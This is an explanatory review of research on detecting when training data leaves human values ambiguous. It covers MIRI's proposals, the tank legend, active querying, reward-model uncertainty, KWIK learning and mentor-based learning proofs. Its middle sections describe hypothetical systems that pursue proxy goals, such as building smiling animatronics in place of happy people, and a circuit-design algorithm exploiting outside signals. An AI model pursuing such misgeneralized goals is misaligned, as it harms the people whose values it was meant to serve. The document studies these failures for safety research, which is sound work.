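# Detecting When Training Data Leaves Human Values Ambiguous: MIRI's Proposal Compared with Active Querying and Reward-Model Uncertainty

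## The problem MIRI posed and the tools machine learning had for it

In machine learning, inductive ambiguity occurs when the training data fits two or more concepts or goals that disagree about new cases. A program that learns from labelled examples searches for a rule that reproduces the labels, and usually many rules do. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a simple case in a talk published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017). In her example, every photograph in the training set shows either a house cat or a dog. "Cat" and "house cat" fit the labels equally well, so the data does not determine how the program should classify a lion, but the program will classify it anyway. Testing the program on more photographs from the same collection will not reveal the ambiguity, because the two rules agree on all of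 them.

Misclassifying a lion only produces a wrong label, but a system that learns the wrong goal in this way can do much more harm. Engineers cannot write down everything people care about, so they train systems on human judgements of good and bad behaviour and rely on the systems to generalise. Between 2014 and 2016 MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of very capable AI, asked for systems that would notice when such judgements fit several goals and ask a human which one was intended. Machine learning had partial answers at the time and has more now. A learner can choose which questions to put to people, estimate how unsure it is about what they value, and act cautiously where that uncertainty is high.

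### The tank story

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains the problem with an old story about a classifier trained to pick out photographs of woods with a tank hidden among the trees. The photographers took their pictures of empty woods on a sunny day and their pictures of tanks on the next day, which was cloudy. The classifier did very well, even on photographs held back from training, but did badly on new ones because it had learned to measure brightness.

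A year later, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 list of eight research problems by MIRI's Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, described a network with a different task, telling Soviet tanks from American ones. In the training data, the Soviet tanks were all in sunshine and the American tanks were all under cloud. The researchers became suspicious because the network did so well with so little data. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would recognise that its data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and would ask the user about one.

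Both texts cite a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, but the article's version of the story differs from both of theirs. In the article, the tanks are in sunshine, the empty woods are under cloud, and there are no Soviet tanks. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), noticed that the brothers call the story a "legend" in the article, while Hubert Dreyfus tells it in nearly the same words without that qualification in a book he published the same year.

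The tank story is probably a legend. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected dozens of retellings and could trace none to a first-hand source. They disagree about the decade, the army, the place, the number of photographs and what the net had learned to detect instead of tanks (shadows, clouds, the time of day, a badly developed roll of film). The story most likely began with a question from the audience at a talk. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a net trained to detect tanks, where he suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. The closest real project is described in *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964), which applied a two-level statistical classifier to complex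 targets in aerial photographs. The paper reported no such failure, and Kanal later remembered the method working well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The version with Soviet and American tanks had appeared by 2000 in a tutorial for a neural-network library.

The tank story is therefore an illustration and should carry no weight as evidence. Milder cases do exist. Taylor and colleagues relay an example from the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory once trained a classifier to tell types of insect apart on microscope slides. The slides for different insects had been prepared on different days, and the classifier learned to distinguish them by the size of the bubbles in the slides. Branwen also cites a 2011 comparison by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which the accuracy of a car detector trained on one image collection fell from 57% to 36% on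 another, a real loss that still left the detector far from useless. Branwen thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger for image classifiers, because modern networks train on large and varied collections in which a shortcut as crude as overall brightness rarely works, and that systems optimising for the wrong goal deserve more concern.

### Happy people and animatronics

Soares also wrote about systems with the wrong goal. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presented his paper as the last of six reports describing the institute's research agenda. In the paper, he imagines a system that builds a model of the world, predicts the outcomes of its possible actions, rates those outcomes and takes the action with the best-rated result. Labelled examples adjust the ratings. Each way of rating outcomes amounts to a reward hypothesis, a function that scores every outcome and represents one candidate account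 of what people value.

Suppose the programmers supply many real cases of happy human beings, rated high, and many of pointless suffering, rated low. The simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are very valuable. A system with that goal has reason to build animatronics, mechanical figures that imitate happy people. The programmers could have prevented this by including a few examples of such figures labelled worthless, but Soares finds it entirely plausible that nobody would think to do so, because the point is too obvious to people for anyone to write down.

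He shows why a system that maximises its ratings is so likely to run into the gap by picturing a space with three dimensions: the number of human-shaped objects that show what looks like happiness, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience lies in a small region of this space, where the objects are roughly two metres tall and matter morally. Inside that region, "more smiling figures" and "more happy people" rank outcomes the same way, so no number of examples from it can distinguish the two. But the highest counts lie far outside it, because small figures are easier to make in bulk, and the smallest things that can mimic emotion have little moral worth. A search for the highest score therefore leads towards outcomes that the reward hypotheses rank differently, whereas a tank classifier meets a misleading photograph only by chance.

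The programmers also can't list every relevant quantity in advance. Soares gives the example of an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, published in 2002, in which an evolutionary algorithm was to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm worked on a physical board and turned the printed tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby machines. On an abstract model containing only the features people thought relevant, it would have produced a standalone oscillator, because no one had considered that the circuit might use outside signals.

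### The proposal and its first difficulty

Soares requires a safe value learner to identify new dimensions that plausibly matter and on which it has no training data, and to query its operators about them. The open technical problem is how to take a data set that classifies outcomes in terms of some world model and find the dimensions along which it gives little information. MIRI calls this "inductive ambiguity identification", a name from a 2014 agenda by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. In the happiness example, a system that met the requirement would detect that every happy thing in its data had a brain and ask whether a smiling figure without one counts as happy, and a single answer would rule out the animatronics.

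The training data is uninformative about almost everything. Soares describes a system that asks about wind patterns for a week, then differences in elevation for another, and reaches the question of brains long after the programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than wind, but the system can't make that distinction unless somebody builds it in. The hard part of the proposal is therefore specifying what "plausibly" means. Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, or looking for a compact criterion that identifies the important ambiguities. He also suggests that a good enough model of human beings might already contain the answer.

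Roboticists still face the same difficulty. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a nearby laptop at varying distances. This variation could mean that the distance doesn't matter to the person, or that the person wasn't paying attention to it. In their model, a demonstration τ has probability proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)), where φᵢ is a feature such as distance to the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person values it and βᵢ is how carefully they demonstrated it. When βᵢ is near zero, every value of θᵢ makes the data about equally likely, so the demonstrations cannot reveal θᵢ.

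Merker and colleagues measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compare this with simulated runs in which a controller either pursued the feature or ignored it. If a feature varies as it does when ignored, the robot may ask about it. The robot says it is uncertain how to handle the feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and requests more demonstrations with that feature in mind. To avoid questions about irrelevant features such as wind, they use a language model to judge which features people are likely to care about in the task. In a simulated tabletop task and a user study with a physical arm, these targeted questions recovered people's preferences significantly better than random questions or passive data collection did.

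This is good evidence that the two-part proposal can work on a small scale. But the method starts from a list of candidate features, which Soares's system would have to discover for itself. The method also uses high variation as its signal, so it would miss the neglected feature in the animatronics case. That feature does not vary, because every happy person in the data has a brain.

### One uncertain edge or several concepts

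Computer scientists have long studied learners that ask questions, and many algorithms learn a category from as few labels as possible. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on a wiki-like site where MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and others wrote about alignment, explains why detecting ambiguity may be a different problem. Brightness is a very simple concept, so a learner in the tank story would probably find it first. If the learner then tried to locate the exact edge of that concept, it would show the user random fields of pixels at intermediate light levels. The user, not knowing what the learner was testing, would label all of them "not tanks". After many such questions, the learner would have located a brightness boundary very precisely and concluded that only very sunny pictures count, when brightness was the wrong concept to begin with.

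A person looking at the same photographs might have wondered whether the labels meant tanks, sunny days or bright pictures, and would have asked which. MIRI wanted a learner that could likewise notice when more than one reasonable concept fits the data. A shorter version, Arbital's *inductive ambiguity*, adds that the learner should check even when one concept is far simpler than the others. This goes against the common statistical habit of giving the simplest adequate explanation most of the probability.

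The page offers only sketches of a solution. One is to look for features that the positive examples share but the learned concept does not use. For example, the photographs labelled "tank" all contain a tank, which a pure brightness detector ignores. Another is to block the concept just learned and train again to see whether a substantially different one also fits. In a comment, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that even a moderately sophisticated reasoner could work out what was going on, for instance by predicting what a human would say about a new picture. For him, the open question is whether the system is motivated to use that knowledge. According to a reply on the page, this is circular, because a system that is still learning by induction what a "user" is or "wants" cannot presuppose that it has already solved this problem.

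### Zero significant mistakes

Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", because one small mistake can be catastrophic in a safety-critical system. They also wanted methods that would keep working as systems became much more capable, which rules out any method that depends on the system never discovering some fact or strategy. The existing techniques all fell short of this standard, for different reasons.

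Ordinary neural networks were the least suited to the problem because they tend to be overconfident and do not flag ambiguous cases by default. A Bayesian classifier does better in principle because it keeps a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single best setting. If one of those parameters, L, represents how much light levels matter, the tank photographs leave L undetermined, and the classifier becomes uncertain about exactly those pictures whose label depends on it. But this works only if the model contains something like L, and Taylor and colleagues regarded finding the right variables as quite difficult in practice.

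Active learning, or active querying, lets the learner choose which questions to put to a human. In the version Taylor and colleagues describe, the learner keeps every hypothesis that explains the training data well enough and requests labels that will eliminate some of them. In the tank example, it could ask about a picture of an American tank on a sunny day, and the user's label would rule out the brightness hypothesis. It can ask this useful question because its hypotheses include "tank type" as well as "brightness". Arbital's example of the grey pixel fields is less hopeful because the learner there considers only different brightness thresholds.

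The guarantees for active learning also require strong assumptions, either that the class of hypotheses is very simple or that new cases come independently from the same distribution as the training data. Deployment breaks the second assumption, sometimes because of the system itself. For example, the Soviets might learn about the classifier and start disguising their tanks as American ones. This difference between the situations in training and those met afterwards is called distribution shift. Taylor and colleagues noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, raised the same technical challenge under the heading of robustness to distributional change.

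Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels for each case and guarantees that the set contains the true one, say, 95% of the time. Meeting that guarantee usually requires returning several labels for an ambiguous picture, which flags the ambiguity. The guarantee holds only if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and this is only slightly weaker than requiring independent draws from one distribution. A 95% guarantee is also the wrong kind, because it permits 50,000 misses in a million decisions and doesn't prevent them from falling on the decisions that matter most. The closest method to what Taylor and colleagues wanted was "Knows What It Knows" learning, in which the learner may decline to answer, but efficient algorithms existed only for simple classes of hypotheses.

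It is a very high bar. A method can fall far short of it and still prevent many errors, which would make it useful in most engineering fields. MIRI did not get far with the agenda. It reported in *2017 in review* (2018) that it had reduced its focus on the 2016 problems, which it still considered highly important but had found "less obviously tractable" than its other work.

### Reward models and their uncertainty

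Most of the later evidence concerns reward models. A reward model is a model, nowadays usually a neural network, that developers train on human judgements to predict how good people will find an output or a behaviour. It takes in an output and returns a number, r. People are poor at giving consistent scores, so developers usually show a rater two outputs, A and B, and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry formula links the scores to the choices:

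P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a score on its own has no meaning. The finished model is a single reward hypothesis out of the many that would have fitted the same comparisons.

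The same probability in the formula can reflect two kinds of uncertainty, so it does not by itself measure how unsure the model is. The model might give 50% for a pair of jokes over which a thousand raters split evenly, and also for a happy person beside a smiling animatronic when the training data contained nothing like that pair. The jokes are a case of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the answers, such as disagreement among raters, and which more labels do not remove. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, as with the animatronic, is called epistemic, and more labels could reduce it, perhaps only a handful. A system choosing which questions to ask has to estimate the epistemic part. Taylor's talk makes the same distinction. The true answer for a picture is the probability that a human will label it a cat, each actual label is the flip of a coin with that weight, and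 ambiguity means not knowing the weight.

Developers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble. They train several models for the same job, using different random seeds or different data, and treat disagreement among the models as uncertainty. Taylor illustrated the idea with four positive and four negative points on a plane, and four different boundaries that each separate the two groups correctly. A new point is ambiguous if some boundaries place it with the positive points and others with the negative points, and the system should ask about it.

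Entropy puts a figure on this. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p it is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction measures the total uncertainty, the average of the members' own entropies estimates the aleatoric part, and the difference estimates the epistemic part. Take an ensemble of two. If both members give 50%, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, their average is again 50% and the total again 1 bit, but each member alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so 0.92 bits are epistemic. (Anyone who compares raw reward scores in place of probabilities must first put the members on a common scale, because each has its own arbitrary zero.)

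An ensemble detects ambiguity only when its members disagree. If ten tank classifiers have all learned to classify by brightness, they will agree about a Soviet tank photographed on a cloudy day, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty will be low even though it should be high.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that the claims it makes at 70% come true 70% of the time. Researchers commonly check this by grouping predictions by stated probability and comparing each group with what happened. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. A model can be perfectly calibrated and have learned nothing, for example if it answers 50% for every pair and the order of the two outputs is shuffled. Calibration also depends on the cases tested, so a model that is calibrated on data like its training data can lose calibration after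 a distribution shift. For a reward model, researchers check predictions against raters' choices, so if raters cannot tell an animatronic from a person on a screen, a perfectly calibrated model will rate the two alike.

Two separate questions remain. The first is whether anyone can build a reward model whose uncertainty is calibrated, including on the unfamiliar cases that a search for high reward turns up. The second is whether a system with that uncertainty would do what MIRI asked, which is to raise the question of brains before the question of wind and in the end make no significant mistake. The answer could be yes to one and no to the other. Judgments made with calibrated 99% confidence are still wrong about once in a hundred times, and a careful probability distribution over reward hypotheses is of little use if the right hypothesis is missing. On the other hand, a crude and badly calibrated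 warning might be enough if it reliably made the system stop and ask in the few cases where a mistake would be serious.

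## Proofs about learners that can say they do not know

MIRI's demand for zero significant mistakes had a precedent in "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) ruled out wrong answers and proved limits on how often the learner would have to decline to answer. The idea came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. Several of the field's exploration algorithms with strong guarantees kept track of which parts of their environment they had learned accurately, and KWIK was an attempt to isolate what made this work.

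### The game

KWIK learning is a game between a learner and an environment. Both know a set of hypotheses H, a tolerance ε and an acceptable probability of failure δ. The environment secretly picks one hypothesis from H, called h*, to be the truth. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The environment presents an input x.
2. The learner either predicts a value or outputs the symbol ⊥, which stands for "I don't know".
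3. If a prediction differs from h*(x) by more than ε, the learner loses the whole game.
4. After ⊥, the learner receives a label for x, which may be noisy.

The learner must win with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of times it outputs ⊥ must stay within a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. The environment may choose the most difficult inputs, and new cases need not resemble old ones, so a KWIK guarantee would still hold if the Soviets disguised their tanks. The learner only decides whether to answer each case it receives, whereas in active querying it could choose its own questions.

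When H is finite and the labels contain no noise, a simple method called enumeration wins the game. The learner keeps every hypothesis that agrees with all the labels so far. If these hypotheses all predict the same label for a new input, the learner outputs that label, which must be right because h* is one of them. If any two disagree, it outputs ⊥, receives the true label, and discards every hypothesis that predicted a different one. Each ⊥ therefore eliminates at least one hypothesis. Since h* is never discarded, the learner outputs ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times.

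Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar that has n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict the fights without knowing who the two are. There are n(n − 1) possible pairs. With 20 customers that makes 380 pairs, so the owner will be unsure on at most 379 evenings, although more than a million groups could walk in.

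### Three hypotheses about tanks

The same method handles the tank story, provided that someone supplies the right hypotheses. In MIRI's version, with the American tanks under cloud and the Soviet tanks in sunshine, suppose the learner considers three accounts of what the label "American tank" means:

| Picture | h1: American | h2: dark picture | h3: American and dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, dark (in training) | yes | yes | yes |
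| Soviet, sunny (in training) | no | no | no |
| American, sunny (new) | yes | no | no |
| Soviet, dark (new) | no | yes | no |

All three fit the training data. When a sunny American tank arrives, h1 disagrees with the other two, so the learner asks. The user answers "yes", and only h1 is left. If a dark Soviet tank arrives first, the answer "no" rules out only h2, and the learner needs a second question when it meets a sunny American tank. It never needs more than two questions, which matches the limit of |H| − 1.

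Without h1, the learner never considers "American" on its own. It still asks about the dark Soviet tank, because h2 and h3 disagree, and the answer rules out h2. When a sunny American tank arrives, the learner wrongly labels it "no" without asking, because only h3 is left, and it will make the same mistake on every later sunny American tank. Changing the order doesn't help. If the sunny American tank comes first, h2 and h3 both give "no", so the learner's first answer is wrong.

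This case violates realizability, the assumption that the correct hypothesis is among those the learner considers. Li and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and list learning without it as an open problem. Their definition also makes the failure hard to notice, because it limits how often the learner can output ⊥ even when the truth lies outside H, where its predictions need not be accurate. A learner with the wrong hypotheses therefore stops outputting ⊥ just as a learner with the right ones does, and so appears competent. Enumeration can expose the problem only if some label contradicts every surviving hypothesis, and the learner sees a label only when it outputs ⊥. With h1 missing, it stops outputting ⊥ before any such label can arrive.

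### The price of a larger set of hypotheses

Giving a KWIK learner many more hypotheses makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but can also lead to more questions. The learner asks whenever any two of its hypotheses disagree about the current case. If some of them concern wind patterns, it will ask about wind, because KWIK has no way to mark some disagreements as more important than others. Soares had identified deciding which disagreements matter as the hard part of the proposal. For a finite set of hypotheses with no further structure, the worst-case number of questions also grows linearly with the size of the set.

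Structure in the problem can limit how often the learner outputs ⊥, even when the set of hypotheses is infinite. Li and colleagues consider a traveller choosing between routes, where the cost of each road is a weighted sum of d known features and the weights are unknown. Suppose a road with features (1, 1, 1) cost 3 and a road with features (1, 0, 0) cost 1. By subtraction, a road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, whatever the weights are. The cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1) is still undetermined, so the learner outputs ⊥ there. Each ⊥ adds a direction that the earlier roads did not cover, and there are only d directions, so the learner needs at most d questions. Ordinary regression would probably have settled on weights of (1, 1, 1). In the paper's example, a traveller relying on that guess permanently takes a route costing 13 when one costing 12 is available.

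A learner needs more data to be certain when the answers it gets are noisy, as human raters' answers are, because raters disagree with one another and with themselves. In the simplest noisy case, predicting the probability that a biased coin lands heads, the learner needs about ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) flips to come within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ. It needs 185 flips to be 95% sure of coming within 0.1, and more than 18,000 to come within 0.01. For linear functions, noise raises the limit on questions from d to the order of d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, that is roughly ten million questions instead of ten.

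Some very simple sets of hypotheses take many questions to learn even without noise. Suppose that exactly one combination of n yes-or-no features is dangerous and the learner doesn't know which. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) points out that in the worst case the learner has to ask 2ⁿ − 1 times before it is sure, because each answer of "safe" rules out only one combination. With 20 features that is over a million questions. A learner allowed one mistake could answer "safe" every time, but its mistake would be on the dangerous combination. Li and colleagues give a similar result for rules that require several features to be present together. A learner that guesses can learn such a rule with n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions.

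*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) places KWIK, where the learner may make no mistakes, at one end of a scale and the older mistake-bound model, where it may never decline to answer, at the other. Allowing just one mistake greatly reduces the number of questions a KWIK learner may need to ask. Suppose the learner has N hypotheses that give yes-or-no answers, and it is told if it makes a mistake. When the hypotheses disagree, it asks for the answer if the smaller side has at least √N members. Each such question removes at least √N hypotheses, so there can be at most √N of these questions. If the smaller side has fewer members, the learner gives the majority's answer. If that answer is wrong, fewer than √N hypotheses remain, and it can finish by enumeration. In all, it asks fewer than 2√N questions. With a million hypotheses, allowing one mistake, which MIRI's standard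 forbids, lowers the limit from 999,999 questions to 2,000.

### Attempts to do without the right hypothesis

In 2011, Szita and Szepesvári proposed agnostic KWIK, which doesn't require the truth to be in H. As *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) summarises the condition, some hypothesis in H must lie within a known distance Δ of the truth. In the traveller example, if each road's cost may differ by Δ from the best linear rule, the deduced cost of 2 could be off by as much as 3Δ, and longer chains of deduction can produce larger errors. Taylor and colleagues noted in 2016 that the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of features even for linear hypotheses, whereas standard KWIK without noise needs only one label per feature. The learner must also know Δ, and therefore how wrong its best hypothesis is. In the tank example with h1 missing,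 the best hypothesis is wrong about every sunny American tank, so Δ would take its maximum value and the condition would offer no protection.

KWIK treats declining as a temporary phase, but *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* lets the learner decline indefinitely and compares it with classifiers that may also decline. This comparison is meaningful even when no hypothesis fits the data. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets an adversary choose the test cases freely. Its learner studies labelled training examples together with the whole batch of unlabelled test cases, and may refuse to classify some of them. For sets of rules of limited complexity, the paper proves that the learner makes few errors on the test cases and refuses few cases of the kind it trained on. The learner may still refuse every unfamiliar case, and the proof assumes that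 the true rule belongs to the set.

Jessica Taylor took a Bayesian approach. In the talk that MIRI published, she objected to realizability on the ground that the actual universe will not be among a system's hypotheses, because those have to fit inside the system. She proposed to start from a prior Q, the probability that the system gives each possible rule f for labelling inputs, and to admit that Q is wrong. Some unknown prior P is the right one. The system should then perform almost as well as if it had known P, provided that Q contains a "grain of truth":

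Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f.

Here k is a fixed number, and a smaller k means a better prior. The condition holds exactly when Q is a mixture in which P has weight 1/k and some other distribution has the rest. This is because subtracting P(f)/k from Q(f) for every f leaves values that are never negative and add up to 1 − 1/k, so dividing them by 1 − 1/k gives a probability distribution.

Under this condition, if the system's beliefs Q give a policy probability q of leading to disaster, the true probability under P is at most kq. If k is 1,000, a system that keeps its own estimate of disaster below one in a million therefore keeps the true risk below one in a thousand. This guarantee would be useful because the system wouldn't have to identify the right component of its beliefs beforehand or express its ambiguity as a disagreement between separate hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues suggested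 that a system could hold one joint distribution over the answers to all possible questions, though reasoning with the full distribution would be intractable.

The grain of truth can still be missing. In the tank example, a system that gives h1 no probability violates the condition for every k, unless h1 was impossible. The condition also helps little if Q gives the right rule a tiny probability. If that probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the rule is in fact certain, k is at least 2¹⁰⁰, and no realistic degree of caution would make kq small. Taylor reported early signs that a system could do well and avoid catastrophes under this assumption in some settings, such as learning from a stream of labelled examples. The work was unfinished when she described it, first in a MIRI talk in August 2016.

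### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), from Berkeley, relaxes the rule against mistakes without accepting catastrophes. In its model, an agent meets a new input in each of T rounds and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all T rounds safely. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor.

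Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The aim is for both total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. Most learning theory requires only a small average regret per round, which would be too weak here. An agent that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe each round has an average payoff of 0.999, but it has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds.

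The agent cannot meet both aims in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds with a question approaches zero, then in the worst case the regret approaches 1, its maximum, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their proof divides the range of possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is which in one section doesn't help in the next. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. In an example with a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the risk from the wrong action rises from zero at the edge of a section to one in 20,000 at its middle. These small risks add up over so many rounds that an agent that guesses wrong half the time in the sections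 it never asked about has less than one chance in 70,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

To get a positive result, the researchers restrict the mentor's policy to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity in two ways:

- The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign every possible combination of two actions. For rules of the form "act if x is above some threshold", it is 1. With two inputs, no such rule acts on the lower one and refrains on the higher one.
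- The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary choosing every input can force on the best possible learner. For thresholds it is infinite, because the adversary can always pick a point in the gap that the learner has not yet settled.

The proof works if the Littlestone dimension is finite. A finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary must spread its inputs out instead of choosing each one exactly.

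The other assumption, local generalization, is that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, taking the mentor's action for x′ when the input is really x may change the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm most of the time. Before it acts, it looks up the most similar past situation in which the mentor, when asked, took the action it is about to take. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the loss from each, so the total loss can shrink to zero.

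With inputs of n dimensions, regret falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants. A later version of the proof lowers the exponent for questions to (2n+1)/(2n+2), with regret falling as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Over a million rounds, again ignoring constants, the later formula gives about 32,000 questions in one dimension, 534,000 in ten and 934,000 in a hundred. In ten dimensions, the regret factor takes 10²² rounds to fall to a tenth. The agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but with complex inputs this would take too long to be practical.

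### How the mentor results differ from KWIK

The mentor theorem covers problems that KWIK learning cannot handle. No KWIK algorithm exists for thresholds, because an environment that chooses every input can keep presenting points inside the unsettled gap, and the learner would have to output ⊥ each time. The agent in the mentor theorem may guess once the gap is narrow, since a mistake there does little harm.

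The two kinds of learner also react differently to a missing hypothesis. Plaut and colleagues still assume that the mentor's policy belongs to the known class, and without that assumption their limit on the number of mistakes fails. But the distance check doesn't use the hypotheses, so the limit on how bad each mistake can be still holds. For example, the learner that lacks h1 is about to label a sunny American tank "no". The nearest picture to which the user has answered "no" may be a sunny Soviet tank. If the distance measure puts American and Soviet tanks far apart, the distance check will make the learner ask, even though none of its hypotheses gives it a reason to.

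If the measure mainly reflects brightness, the two pictures will be close together, and the agent will not ask and will be wrong. Local generalization would then be false for any modest value of L. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar medical case in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure would have to treat the two as unlike. The agent only needs to obtain distances from the measure, not understand it, but the measure must already reflect what matters. For example, a person and a convincing animatronic look alike but differ greatly in moral worth. The difficulty that Soares found in the word "plausibly" therefore remains, but it now concerns the measure of similarity instead of the list of hypotheses.

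Plaut and colleagues could not drop the assumption of local generalization. In an appendix, they consider a very easy learning problem, in which the mentor takes one action inside a single interval and another everywhere else, and inputs arrive uniformly at random. Even here, without local generalization, one wrong action can be fatal, and an agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds is again almost certain to take one.

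### Irreversible actions, with and without a mentor

The model so far compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs. It counts the immediate risk of each action, but it doesn't penalise an agent whose actions leave it in a worse position than the mentor would have reached. Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents whose actions change the state of the world, sometimes irreversibly. They use what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem to show why the agent needs a mentor. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent that learns only by trying can't tell which is which before choosing.

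Their theorem covers agents that must earn reward as well as stay safe. It compares a history in which the agent acts from the start with a separate one in which the mentor does, so later losses caused by the agent's early mistakes count against it. They prove that the agent's total shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe model, where regret is now the sum of the differences in payoff between mentor and agent. An early irreversible error can at worst spoil every later round, and the chance of such an error shrinks as T grows. The average shortfall per round therefore approaches zero, and so does the rate at which the agent asks questions. These guarantees are relative to the mentor, who need not be perfect, so if the mentor is careless, the theorem guarantees only an agent that is about as careless.

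An uncertain agent may have nobody to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either follow an existing policy or do nothing, which always earns zero. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its results change gradually as inputs become less familiar. The agent learns nothing when it does nothing, whereas a KWIK learner receives a label when it outputs ⊥.

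They prove that an agent that always tries the policy in the first round, as many standard algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. A cautious agent can do better by trying the policy only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs and stopping wherever the evidence already shows harm. It widens this region for longer time horizons. If inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, its average regret approaches zero. But no algorithm can guarantee this if every input is far from familiar. The agent cannot find out whether the policy works there without risking a disaster, and if it never tries, it may pass up a reward in every round. An answer from a mentor would let it learn without taking that risk.

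### What the theorems imply for neural networks

These proofs don't give developers a practical way to train a neural network with a guarantee. Enumeration is safe because the learner answers only when every surviving hypothesis agrees. A large network can usually fit its training data whichever label a new picture is given, so the networks that fit the data will nearly always include some that disagree about the label. A strict KWIK learner would therefore ask about almost everything. An ensemble avoids this by keeping only a few networks, but their agreement doesn't show that the other networks that fit equally well would agree. Taylor and colleagues proposed extending KWIK to neural networks as a research topic, and expected that this would very likely need different statistical assumptions.

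The mentor theorem is formally closer to covering networks, since a network of fixed size that chooses between two actions normally has a finite VC dimension. But that dimension grows with the number of adjustable weights, and the limit on regret grows in proportion to it. With a VC dimension of a billion and one-dimensional inputs, the later version of the limit is uninformative until about 10³⁶ rounds have passed. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation and assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its world. It also needs exact distances between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and they call that a major open problem. Their conference slides list language models under future work. Experiments can go ahead without a theorem, and *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little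 Help From a Mentor* (2024), from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), reports that asking for help when uncertain mostly works but current methods have substantial weaknesses.

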